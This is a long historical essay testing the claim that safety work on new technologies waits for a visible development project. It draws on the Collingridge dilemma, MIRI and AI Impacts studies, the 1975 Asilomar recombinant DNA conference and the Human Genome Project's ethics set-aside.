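# Does safety work on a new technology wait for a visible development project?

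## What the claim says and how history can test it

New technologies sometimes bring dangers that people can reduce in advance by studying the hazard, writing rules for handling it or setting up a body to enforce the rules. A common claim is that people rarely start this work until somebody is visibly building the technology with substantial funding. Today the claim comes up mostly in arguments about AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. There it can be used either to explain why so few researchers took up the problem early or to advise waiting.

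We can check the claim against seven cases: recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists combine from different organisms), the Human Genome Project, nanotechnology, nuclear weapons, encryption that can withstand quantum computers, mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and AI alignment. Each has a record of warnings, safety work and spending.

### Four claims under one name

At least four claims go by the same words, and evidence that sinks one of them can leave the others afloat.

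1. No safety work precedes a visible project. A single piece of work from before the project, with a date on it, refutes this.
2. No funded safety work precedes a visible project. Refuting this takes a grant, a budget line or a binding rule from before the project. A scientist worrying at weekends is not enough.
3. The scale of safety work follows the project. One early grant does no damage here. Counter-evidence would be a run of figures for money or people that climbs well before the project starts, stays flat for years after it, or jumps for some unrelated reason.
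4. Useful safety work cannot begin before the project. Against this one needs early work that later people actually used, and some reason to think they would have done worse by starting from nothing.

The claims about work, money and scale describe what people do. The claim about usefulness is a judgement about what is worth doing, and a list of dates cannot settle it. All three descriptions could be true even if people were foolishly neglecting problems they could have solved early, and all three could be false even if people kept doing early work that came to nothing. The economist Robin Hanson's case for waiting requires only a milder judgement, that early effort is possible but achieves less than the same effort would later.

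Anticipatory safety work is work meant to reduce a technology's harms before the technology can cause them. It includes research, rules and institutions, but not warnings alone, because warnings take little effort and people have issued them about nearly everything. A visible development project is a named, funded effort that is known to informed outsiders and aims to build the technology. A flagship project is the largest of these. The definition requires outsiders to know about the project because a secret weapons programme can hardly prompt people who have never heard of it to prepare.

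With those definitions, four dates describe each case: the first public warning, the first work on the risk, the first dedicated funding or rules, and the start of the visible project. In an invented example, an engineer writes in a trade magazine in 1988 that the cables of kites flown three kilometres up to generate electricity will one day bring down an aircraft. In 1993 two graduate students calculate how a snapped cable would fall. Their stipends don't count as dedicated funding because nobody gave them the money for this work. In 1999 an aviation authority pays for a two-year study of the hazard, and in 2001 a group of power companies announces a named programme to build the kites.

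Safety work on kites began eight years before the project and funding began two years before it, so the claims about work and money are both false here. The claim about scale may still hold. If the authority spent £200,000 before 2001 and £20 million in the four years after, nearly all the effort did wait for the builders. The dates don't show whether the early work was useful. That depends on whether the people who eventually wrote the cable rules used the students' calculation or discarded it once they knew what a real cable weighed.

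Even a clear rise in safety work after a project starts does not show that the project caused the rise. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for lessons about AI, lists policies that followed an accident, a scandal or a discovery. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 came a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled ten million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. The National Research Act of 1974, which led to review boards for human-subjects research at federally funded institutions in the United States, came after the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Oil shipping and medical research were already visible before those events, but the rules came only afterward.

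The trigger does not have to involve the technology itself. Opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. AI Impacts connects the rise to mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, though it rates both as having low relevance. Some of these attributions deserve caution. The Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 is famous as a turning point for American nuclear safety, but regulation was already tightening, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dates from 1975. AI Impacts is also less confident in the entries that did not come from a full case study.

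### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known argument about when to act on a new technology comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that people can easily change a technology's course early on, but do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that this knowledge comes late because a technology's form is still shifting at first, and its effects show up only as people turn it into products, deploy them, scale them up and build social and economic life around them. This process also makes the technology hard to reverse.

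The dilemma gives reasons both for and against waiting, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to wait. Ignorance in the early years supports the view that useful work cannot start yet, but control gets harder over time, which is a reason not to wait. A visible project reduces the ignorance and also makes control harder. Once the power companies in the kite example publish a design, outsiders can study its actual hazards, but from the same day staff, suppliers and investors have a stake in keeping that design as it is.

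Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to make decisions easy to correct. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this answer. Collingridge wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that still perform tolerably when somebody makes a mistake, manage how deeply a technology becomes entrenched, and curb the dogmatism of experts. A system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few huge installations. Genus and Stirling add that avoiding big mistakes may require knowledge about a whole class of similar decisions, which people can have before they know how the particular technology will work.

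If accepted, this weakens the claim about usefulness considerably. Nobody in 1988 could have calculated an accident rate for kites, but a rule that kept the first ones few, small and easy to ground would not have needed one. The simple picture of an ignorant early phase and a powerless late one has also drawn criticism. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions its assumptions about time, knowledge and who has the power to act, and notes that Collingridge criticised the dilemma himself.

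### The search for comparable efforts

Much of the historical work on this question began as a test of the mission of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wanted to influence AI decades before the systems it worried about arrived. In 2013 its director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked Jonah Sinick to develop the best version of the objection that, even if such AI is coming, no one could know what to do about it so far ahead. Targeted action might lose its effect over time, miss the problem or make it worse. If so, it would be more sensible to improve people's general ability to handle crises than to work on the specific technical problem. Sinick's *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013) introduced the project and listed eleven candidate cases, from the chemist Svante Arrhenius's prediction of global warming in 1896 to long-term research on computer security.

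MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades* (2013) reported the first results, which came from only a few cases, and drew no confident conclusions. In one case, Arrhenius did impressive climate modelling with very little information, but he badly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels and expected the warming to be good for humanity. If people had acted on his forecast by burning more, they would probably have done harm, so a correct early warning does not guarantee useful early work. In another, the Ford Foundation set up a think tank in India about ten years before the country's 1991 economic crisis. According to the development economist Lant Pritchett, the think tank seemed to achieve nothing for a decade and then shaped a recovery worth trillions of dollars. His account suggests that early work can look worthless for years before it proves useful, but Sinick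 could find no way to check whether it was true.

Two years later Katja Grace, also working for MIRI, narrowed the search. She spoke with Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, about what made AI safety efforts look unpromising to him, and turned his doubts into a checklist. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, and later AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* looked for past efforts with six features:

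- The predicted event is relatively unlike problems people have seen before.
- Highly credentialed scientists are not very concerned.
- The prediction is complicated, more so than the basic physics of climate change.
- The response is useful mainly against the predicted danger. Basic research that would be worth doing anyway does not fit.
- The response is a single attempt, with little feedback along the way about whether it is working.
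- People begin to act fifteen years or more before they expect the event.

Each item is a reason to expect failure, and Berger worried that AI safety work had all of them together. If hardly any successful effort in history shares this profile, that looks bad for AI safety. But AI Impacts saw a gap in this inference, because successes could be rare either because few people tried or because most attempts failed. One success in three attempts over a century would be a thin record but hardly a discouraging one, while one success in three hundred attempts would justify pessimism. Telling these cases apart requires counting the attempts as well as the successes, which nobody has done.

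The checklist is also stricter than the claim about visible projects. It counts fifteen years back from the expected harm, whereas the claim concerns the years before somebody starts building. If everyone in the kite example expected commercial kites in 2010, the students' calculation in 1993 passes and the authority's study in 1999 fails, although both came before the project. The checklist also requires a narrowly useful response, which excludes much of what Collingridge recommended. A case can therefore fail Grace's test and still count against the claim. Conversely, AI Impacts rates H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic war, *The World Set Free*, a "moderately good example" of early action, but under the definition of safety work used here the novel is only a warning and doesn't count against the claim.

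Grace's two long case studies gave the optimists limited support. She found that the scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA dealt overwhelmingly with immediate risks. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015) on her study of the physicist Leo Szilard, his secrecy efforts probably slowed the German nuclear project, though perhaps without much effect on the outcome. Berger now runs Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he says the world is now seeing exactly what his colleagues predicted many years ago. That vindicates the forecast, but the Arrhenius case shows that early work can be poorly aimed even when the forecast behind it is right.

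### What a handful of old cases can show

The sample is tiny and not random. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, commented under Sinick's post that many of the listed cases are famous because somebody turned out to be prescient or influential, so the ratio of successes to failures is "almost meaningless". Sinick thought this too strong and replied that he was not simply counting. Shulman was surely right about the ratio. He also allowed that systematic differences between the successes and the failures might be interesting, and a list like this can probably offer little more than that.

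Histories of technology mostly cover things that people built, and this selection can bias the evidence in either direction. Suppose some engineers in 1960 studied the hazards of a machine that was never built. Their study would count against the claim that no safety work comes before a project, but it did no good, so it would also support the claim that early work is useless. Omitting such episodes makes the first claim look stronger than it is and the second look weaker. A sample of completed projects would also omit any technology that people abandoned because early research frightened them, which would be a success for early work.

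Warnings also go missing, because few people keep a record of the ones that led nowhere. The "first" warning in any case may just be the earliest one that somebody later had a reason to cite. Even the old forecasts that survive are hard to grade. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed past forecasts of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because they were too vague to judge.

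These problems matter least for the claims about work and money. Both say that something never happens, so one sound counterexample refutes them, however it was found. But few people would defend a literal "never", so refuting it shows little. The claims about scale and usefulness are more interesting, but they depend on what usually happens, so the bias affects them more. A single well-studied case is also weak evidence of what usually happens. Introducing his history of the atomic bomb, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) warns that the development of such a technology depends partly on chance and might go differently a second time. He compares the history to another traveller's account of a nearby land, which offers useful hints about dangers but is not a map.

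Anyone testing the claim is also free to choose which cases count, and two assessments of Szilard's secret patent differ far more in judgement than in facts. Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and arranged for the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret in 1936. Sinick rejected this as a useful case because he thought the destructive potential was obvious and the danger was hardly remote for a Jewish refugee from the Nazis. AI Impacts called it a reasonably good example because most other scientists showed no interest for at least five years and Szilard may well have expected the weapons to be fifteen years away.

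The start date of a project is just as open to interpretation. Suppose the kite story also included a start-up with one investor and a prototype in 1997. If the project began with the start-up, the aviation authority's money came two years later, and the claim that no funded work comes first survives. If the project began with the power companies' programme in 2001, the same money came first, and the claim is refuted. The fairest check is to use the start date least favourable to the conclusion. A case that seems to refute the claim should still do so at the earliest defensible start date, and a case that seems to support it should still do so at the latest.

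## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They can put the result into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes every time it divides.

Biologists learned to make recombinant DNA in the early 1970s. American laboratories had a set of safety rules less than four years after the first serious objection, and biologists wrote most of those rules themselves. The episode is now the standard example of scientists acting before anyone got hurt, so it matters what prompted them and how far ahead they were looking.

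### From one experiment to national rules

In spring 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some batches of polio vaccine. He planned to put the combined DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June his student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes Pollack calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Donald Fredrickson later ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, so he is well informed but not neutral. Berg consulted colleagues, and by the autumn he had shelved the *E. coli* step.

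The method got much easier in 1972, when a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at a specific sequence, and Mertz found that it leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces of DNA that the enzyme has cut will join, whatever species they come from. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used the enzyme to combine two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic, and the hybrid worked in *E. coli*.

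Boyer described this in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal research meeting in New Hampshire. With half a day of the conference left, two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. In a session of about half an hour on the last morning, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. A smaller majority voted to make the request public, and it appeared as a letter in *Science* that September.

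The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues for a day in April 1974. In July they released a letter, with eleven signatures, calling for a voluntary moratorium on two kinds of experiment while scientists assessed the risks. The first kind gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the second linked DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. The group asked scientists only to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked the NIH for an advisory committee and guidelines, and proposed an international meeting. Nobody could enforce the moratorium, but Grace found that everyone observed it, including scientists who thought it silly.

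The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, about 60 of them from outside the United States, along with 16 journalists and a few lawyers. Working groups had to sort experiments by risk and match each class to a degree of containment. Physical containment meant laboratory precautions and secure rooms. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, pressed for biological containment as well, which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive if they escaped. The risk classes were largely guesswork. One group put "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers insert random fragments of an animal's genome, in the highest class, partly because mammalian DNA seemed more likely to carry something that infects people.

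By the third day, agreement looked doubtful. That evening the law professor Roger Dworkin told the scientists about the damages they might owe if a laboratory worker or a member of the public fell ill. Berg later recalled that some turned pale. The organisers wrote a statement overnight and meant to issue it as their own, because they expected to lose a vote. Brenner forced a vote anyway, and only four or five people opposed the final statement. One of them was James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had signed the moratorium letter seven months before.

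The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines followed in 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, ordinary good practice at an open bench, to P4, a sealed maximum-security laboratory. They also graded host organisms by how poorly they would survive outside the laboratory, and they prohibited some experiments. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its NIH funding. Companies were not bound by the guidelines but followed them anyway, and according to Grace, more rigorously than most universities did.

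### A trigger without a flagship project

No one in this history announced a programme to build recombinant organisms. The NIH funded much of the work, but through grants to individual scientists for their own questions about genes. There were signs of commercial interest, but no flagship project. Cohen and Boyer's universities applied for a patent in 1974, and Eli Lilly, a drug company that made insulin, sent people to Asilomar.

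People were alarmed by how suddenly the work had become easy. Berg told Grace that his own first experiments had needed so many enzymes and so much skill that few others would have attempted them. A year later the materials were on sale and the procedure "could literally be a high school science experiment". Grace notes that leading scientists grew much more worried once less skilled colleagues could use the technique. Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, says that only a handful of laboratories could do such research in 1975, which is hard to reconcile with Berg's account. Perhaps few laboratories had started by then, but many more were about to.

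The claim that safety work waits for a visible project fails here, at least as worded, because binding rules arrived with no such project in sight. The claim holds only if the project is said to have begun in spring 1971 with the preparations in Berg's laboratory, a few months before Pollack's call. But then any experiment on a grant would count as a project, and the claim would amount to little more than that people worry about things somebody is about to do. This weaker claim fits the case rather well.

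### Earlier warnings and the first Asilomar meeting

People had warned about genetic engineering for years. In 1967 Marshall Nirenberg, who helped to decipher the genetic code, wrote in *Science* that researchers would probably be able to program human cells before they could judge the consequences. By 1973 there was a considerable literature on the ethics of altering genes, but most of it concerned what society might do to human beings, and little of it dealt with bacteria accidentally escaping from a laboratory.

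Grace looked for early preparation and found no sign that anyone had foreseen recombinant DNA many years ahead. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, told her that the new methods had completely surprised him, and that he would probably have heard if somebody had predicted them. The older discussion did influence some of the people involved, though this influence did not amount to a precaution. In 1970 Singer invited Berg to dinner with Leon Kass, who wrote on the ethics of the new biology, and Kass afterwards recommended drawing attention to such problems by writing to a journal. Three years later Singer did so, though it is unclear whether Kass's advice played a part.

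After shelving his experiment, Berg asked Pollack to help organise the first Asilomar meeting, which took place in January 1973. The National Science Foundation and the National Cancer Institute paid for it. About a hundred scientists reviewed the evidence on tumour viruses and found none showing that the known ones caused cancer in people. They outlined safety precautions, especially for anyone searching for a human cancer virus. The published proceedings did not mention recombinant DNA.

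Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus that had arisen without gene splicing, and Watson was pressing him for samples. Lewis wanted recipients to acknowledge the hazard in writing and follow precautions. The NIH's Biohazards Committee, founded in 1972, approved the idea, but according to Fredrickson a number of researchers signed the agreement and then broke it. Researchers complied better with the moratorium, which required no signatures.

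Some of the safety work on tumour viruses proved useful for recombinant DNA. By February 1975 the National Cancer Institute had guidelines for handling these viruses, and the working group on viruses proposed treating most recombinant experiments in its area under the existing "moderate risk" rules. It's unclear how much the 1973 meeting influenced those guidelines. Still, the group could borrow from rules written for a different hazard, which is the kind of general knowledge Genus and Stirling had in mind.

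### How far ahead the scientists were looking

Grace wrote her 2015 report to find out whether Asilomar shared the six features that made AI safety work look unpromising. She found a fairly good match on several of them.

The prediction was complicated because judging a single experiment could take knowledge of bacteria, viruses and epidemics, and most participants lacked at least one of these. Feedback was scarce, since nobody can recall an organism that has spread, and learning from a serious escape would have meant great harm. The response was also quite specific to the danger. The moratorium delayed promising research and would have been pointless without the risk, although better laboratory habits were worth having anyway. Grace was less sure how novel the risk was. New organisms from an unnatural source might behave in unfamiliar ways, but biologists already knew about mutants and about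 species that people had carried to new continents, and the precautions were still things like gloves and quarantine. She judged AI risk to be more novel.

Leaders of the field raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, though some eminent colleagues thought they were wrong. The moratorium's signatories included some of the world's best-known molecular biologists, and three of the five people who signed the conference's final report, Berg, Baltimore and Brenner, won Nobel prizes. Grace thought that AI researchers, by contrast, rarely led action on AI risk in 2015.

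The largest difference was in timing. The risks that Asilomar addressed fell far short of the fifteen-year mark, and Grace called them "overwhelmingly immediate". Baltimore told her that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years off, because they were fully occupied with what was already possible. Berg remembered talk of the longer term, but it concerned benefits such as gene therapy and better crops. Grace searched the conference documents for exceptions and found mentions of hazards from large-scale industrial use, but human insulin from engineered bacteria reached clinical trials in 1980, so even this was only about five years away. Laboratories could already do the experiments that participants wanted to put off entirely.

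The rules lasted for decades, but Grace rightly doesn't count this as foresight. A rule written for next month's experiments may still be in force forty years later even if nobody prepared for the dangers of that later time.

Her evidence has limits, because Berg and Baltimore were recalling the meeting forty years later and both had reasons to think well of it. But their memories match documents from the time. They also match the complaint of historians critical of the meeting that the participants considered only the experiments they wanted to do.

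A large and fairly orderly response came together less than two years after the Gordon Conference, with almost no earlier research on the specific problem. This could be read as a reason to wait before starting work on a risk, but the feared harm never occurred, so we can't tell whether the response would have been adequate.

### Whether it worked

The organisms that people feared never appeared. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had by then done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented hazard to public health. This record could mean that Asilomar succeeded or that there was no danger to prevent. Grace mostly took the second view, concluding that Asilomar probably did not avert the dangers it was meant to address because they were almost non-existent.

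Many of Berg's colleagues later thought the scientists should have known the risk was low, since bacteria turn out to take up foreign DNA in nature all the time. At least one person made a similar argument before the conference. In September 1974 Bernard Davis, a Harvard bacteriologist, wrote to Berg that if such hybrids had any advantage in nature they would already be widespread, so only laboratory workers were at risk. According to Fredrickson, the plasmid group also considered in its report to the conference how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to become dangerous, but the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb the report. Scientists did not dismiss that hazard until another conference in 1977.

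Berg replied that they had overestimated the risk, but that caution was sensible when they had no data. He said the members of his committee privately thought the experiments carried little or no risk, though none could say the risk was zero. This seems a fair defence. A small chance of an epidemic can justify a delay of some months, and the absence of an epidemic afterwards does little to show that the chance was zero. Fredrickson would exclude hindsight altogether, counting neither the technology's later benefits nor the absence of disasters.

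It is unclear whether the precautions would have held against a real danger. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, led the effort to breed *E. coli* that would starve outside the laboratory. Decades later, the Harvard geneticist George Church and colleagues found that the disabled strains could survive by feeding on the contents of broken wild bacteria. Grace also considers a case in which dangerous organisms escape about once a month and the rules halve that rate. The rules would halve the harm if each escape caused a stomach ache, but would only delay the disaster by a month if the first escape ended civilisation.

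The clearest gain was in everyday laboratory safety. Biochemists had rushed into the field without training in microbiology. They sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth and poured gallons of live bacteria down the drain, which horrified colleagues who had worked with pathogens. The guidelines made them learn better habits, which also protect people from natural germs, so hardly any of this benefit depended on recombinant DNA being dangerous.

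The safety effort also had drawbacks. Watson complained that for a couple of years he had thought only about regulations. Boyer called the conference a nightmare, and Cohen said that people with contrary views were afraid to speak. Baltimore suspected a less obvious drawback, that worry about engineered weapons may have drawn attention away from natural ones, which he thought were still the more promising choice for an attacker.

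The rules loosened as evidence came in, which the organisers had intended. The NIH made the first substantial relaxation at the end of 1978, and in 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated. In 2019 the NIH ended the advisory committee's review of individual human gene transfer trials. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a single policy for research on biological hazards of all kinds. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final version for that autumn. The proposal would regulate research by its biological hazard, whether or not it involves recombinant DNA, which is arguably what the rules should have done in 1975.

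### Weapons, commerce and the public

Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of people and of biological weapons. Sheldon Krimsky, whose 1982 history of the controversy Grace draws on heavily, objected that the meeting also ignored commercial use and considered only the hazards of experiments that the participants themselves wanted to carry out. Inf'OGM (2025) reports that Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who attended, complained in 1975 that nobody had explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications.

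Forty years after Asilomar, *CRISPR Democracy*, by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that by defining the problem as accidental escape, the scientists had made it one that only they could solve, so everyone else had to defer to them. Senator Edward Kennedy had made a similar criticism at the time, saying that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The conference did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms, which farmers, ecologists and consumers later fought over when companies began to sell genetically modified crops. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) concludes that governing themselves may win scientists autonomy in the short run but breed distrust in the end.

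Two facts that came out later support the critics. Stanford and the University of California had quietly sought their patent before the meeting. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that Berg found out a few weeks beforehand and was horrified. If the news had got out, the organisers would have looked as if they were protecting an investment. The Soviet Union had also recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb says that members of its Asilomar delegation were involved in it.

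Berg and Baltimore, who helped organise the meeting, defended its narrow scope. Both told Grace that the meeting could agree only because it stuck to scientific questions. They felt they had no influence over germ warfare and no standing to settle ethical questions for everyone else. The plasmid group still called for a treaty banning military use, and Baltimore wrote to the American arms control agency afterwards. Sixteen reporters attended the meeting, and Berg credited this openness with winning public trust. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* recounts that when Berg was asked on television in 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he said, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do".

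The organisers seem mostly right about weapons. An agreement among 150 biologists in California probably couldn't have stopped a secret Soviet programme. The patent is more damaging, because the participants were judging a technology without knowing that two of the universities involved hoped to profit from it. The crops are the hardest to assess. A broader meeting in 1975 might have raised the issue earlier, but it would not have prevented mad cow disease or the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which AI Impacts links to the later European opposition.

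Berg also defended the exclusions in 2004, writing that the issues were far off and that scientists accepted that they would deal with them "as they became imminent and estimable". This is an argument for waiting as a deliberate policy. But by the time an issue is imminent, somebody may have a business that depends on it. Berg himself told Grace that the prospect of commercial products ended political interest in banning the research, and that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before companies arrive.

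### The view from 2025

*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes a reunion in 2000, attended by many of the organisers, which concluded that opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised and commercial interests too strong for another meeting like the original. The format still remained popular, and the 2017 Asilomar AI principles came from a meeting at the same site and used the same name.

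In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. Luis Campos, the historian who led the organising, told them that people remember 1975 in three incompatible ways: as a model of responsibility, as a needless disruption of good science, or as a self-serving attempt to escape regulation. There is decent evidence for each. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the original meeting, remembered scientists queuing for the payphone in the breaks. He told the American radio network NPR that they had come to discuss dangers but "were mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". Michigan Public also ran the report, as *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025).

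To answer the old complaints, the new organisers invited social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous communities, and put biological weapons on the agenda. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) still carried an open statement disputing the democratic legitimacy of anything the meeting might propose. The broader participation and agenda also made agreement much harder. The 1975 meeting had one narrow question and settled it with a show of hands, whereas Cobb reports that the 2025 participants could not produce even one position paper for each theme. Instead, they published 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only about a tenth of those present.

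Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told NPR that the original approach suited its time because so few people did the work. He can hardly imagine it succeeding now that the tools are cheap and widespread, and he has also come to think that researchers should not make such decisions alone. But the 2025 meeting looked further ahead than the 1975 one. Its subjects included mirror life, which nobody has yet made. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who has called for a moratorium on mirror life, said the participants would be discussing "technologies that barely exist right now".

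## The Human Genome Project's ethics budget

The Human Genome Project was an international effort to map and sequence all human DNA. It officially ran from 1990 to 2003, and its American planners expected to spend about $3 billion. It was a flagship project with a name, a budget line and a director, unlike the research discussed at Asilomar. It also had money set aside for studying the harm its results might do. James Watson promised that money thirteen years after voting against the final statement at Asilomar.

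People worried about the information in DNA sequences, not about a sequence escaping from a laboratory. An insurer or employer might learn from a cheap genetic test that a healthy person was likely to fall ill, and doctors would be able to predict many diseases years before they could treat them. Americans also had historical reasons to be nervous, including the eugenics movement's forced sterilisations and the sickle-cell screening programmes of the 1970s, which went badly wrong.

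### From a press conference to a federal law

In October 1988 Watson held a press conference about his appointment as head of genome research at the NIH. In response to a reporter's question, he promised 3 to 5 percent of the budget for studies of ethical, legal and social implications, soon shortened to ELSI. Eric Juengst, a bioethicist who ran the ELSI branch at the NIH from 1990 to 1994, writes in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996) that Watson decided alone, though many people wrongly believe that Congress imposed the idea. He says the congressional subcommittee that funded the NIH was as surprised and sceptical as the biologists were.

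Watson said the problems were "with us now, independent of the genome program", but that people would associate them with the program. He thought scientists should spend real money on discussing them. Some of his colleagues disliked the plan. At a briefing in 1990, a senior NIH official asked Watson why he wanted to subsidise the "vacuous pronunciamentos" of self-styled ethicists. Watson answered that the cat was out of the bag, and the official asked, "Why put the cat on TV?"

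A working group on ethics formed in January 1989, and in March the NIH invited the first grant applications. ELSI grants started at 3 percent of the budget of Watson's genome centre and reached 5 percent in 1991, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). The Department of Energy, the project's other American sponsor, had set aside no money for ethics. At a hearing in 1989, Senator Al Gore told one of its officials that the money would be "a signal of whether you are really taken seriously or not". The department then committed 3 percent of its own genome budget.

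Congress then made the NIH share compulsory. Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 287c* dates the provision to 10 June 1993. The law mostly protected an existing programme, which had been making grants for about three years.

People still disagree about Watson's motives. Hanna (1995) reports in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program*, a paper for the Institute of Medicine, that those who worked closely with him thought he was sincere, and that he insisted on giving Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist and known sceptic of the project, a seat on the working group. Other observers called the money an "unavoidable political tax". Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the group, reported that Watson said he had wanted people who would "talk and talk and never get anything done". She had resigned in protest by the time she published this, so her account deserves some caution.

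Watson may well have had both motives. He needed Congress to pay for fifteen years of research, and he warned the Department of Energy that Congress would "chop your head off" if the department didn't fund ethics directly. Either way, the project prompted the funding, even though the ethical problems were older.

### How a set-aside works

Each year, Congress funds the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which grew out of Watson's centre. The statute, printed in FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 285s*, requires the institute's director to reserve a set-aside of at least 5 percent of that money for proposals on ethical and legal issues. The director may spend less only after certifying to two congressional committees that too few proposals met the requirements for review. The official responsible for the science therefore also controls the money for studying its harms, but only Congress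 can change the minimum.

Researchers, mostly at universities, then compete for grants. The institute publishes a list of subjects it wants studied, which in 1990 ranged from insurance and adoption to the history of eugenics, and applicants design their own studies. A panel of specialists reviews each proposal, and then the institute's advisory council does. In Hanna's time, NIH staff assembled a different panel for each proposal, which she thought left nobody with an overview. Sometimes the institute chooses a specific problem and invites bids to study it. Projects the institute initiated received 32 percent of the money in 2020. The researchers publish their findings, and no one in government has to act on them.

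When the parent budget grows, the ethics budget grows too, without a separate political fight. NHGRI's spending on outside research rose from $391 million in 2018 to $437 million in 2021, which raised the 5 percent minimum for ELSI by $2.3 million. Actual ELSI spending rose from $21 million to $23 million. A cut to outside research would lower the minimum in the same way. The minimum doesn't depend on how serious the problems are, so if a new test threatened millions of people in a year when the budget was flat, the minimum would not rise.

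NHGRI applies the 5 percent to the money it gives to outside researchers, as ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) explains. The statute's wording seems broader and could also cover the institute's other spending.

This arrangement complicates the claim that the scale of safety work follows the project. ELSI spending has followed spending on genome research very closely, but a law links the two budgets. So the increase from 2018 to 2021 is not evidence either way about whether anyone saw the dangers getting nearer.

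The set-aside also continued after the project ended. The Department of Energy closed its smaller programme, but the NIH programme grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $18 million in 2013. By then it had awarded nearly $317 million to more than 480 projects, according to *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment* (Benowitz, 2014). The minimum alone came to $23.53 million in 2023. In May 2026 NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026) proposed another round of grants for projects designed by researchers. Despite the guaranteed minimum, NHGRI's advisers thought it "imperative" to tell researchers that the institute still valued the work and still had money for it, according to its *GSWG Council Update* (2026).

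### The work that came before

Watson was right that the problems did not start with his project. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, was publishing on genetics in 1972, and the National Academy of Sciences issued a report on genetic screening in 1975. In the early 1980s the President's Commission, which studied medical ethics, published one report on screening and another, *Splicing Life*, on gene therapy. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which did research for Congress, studied employers' use of genetic information.

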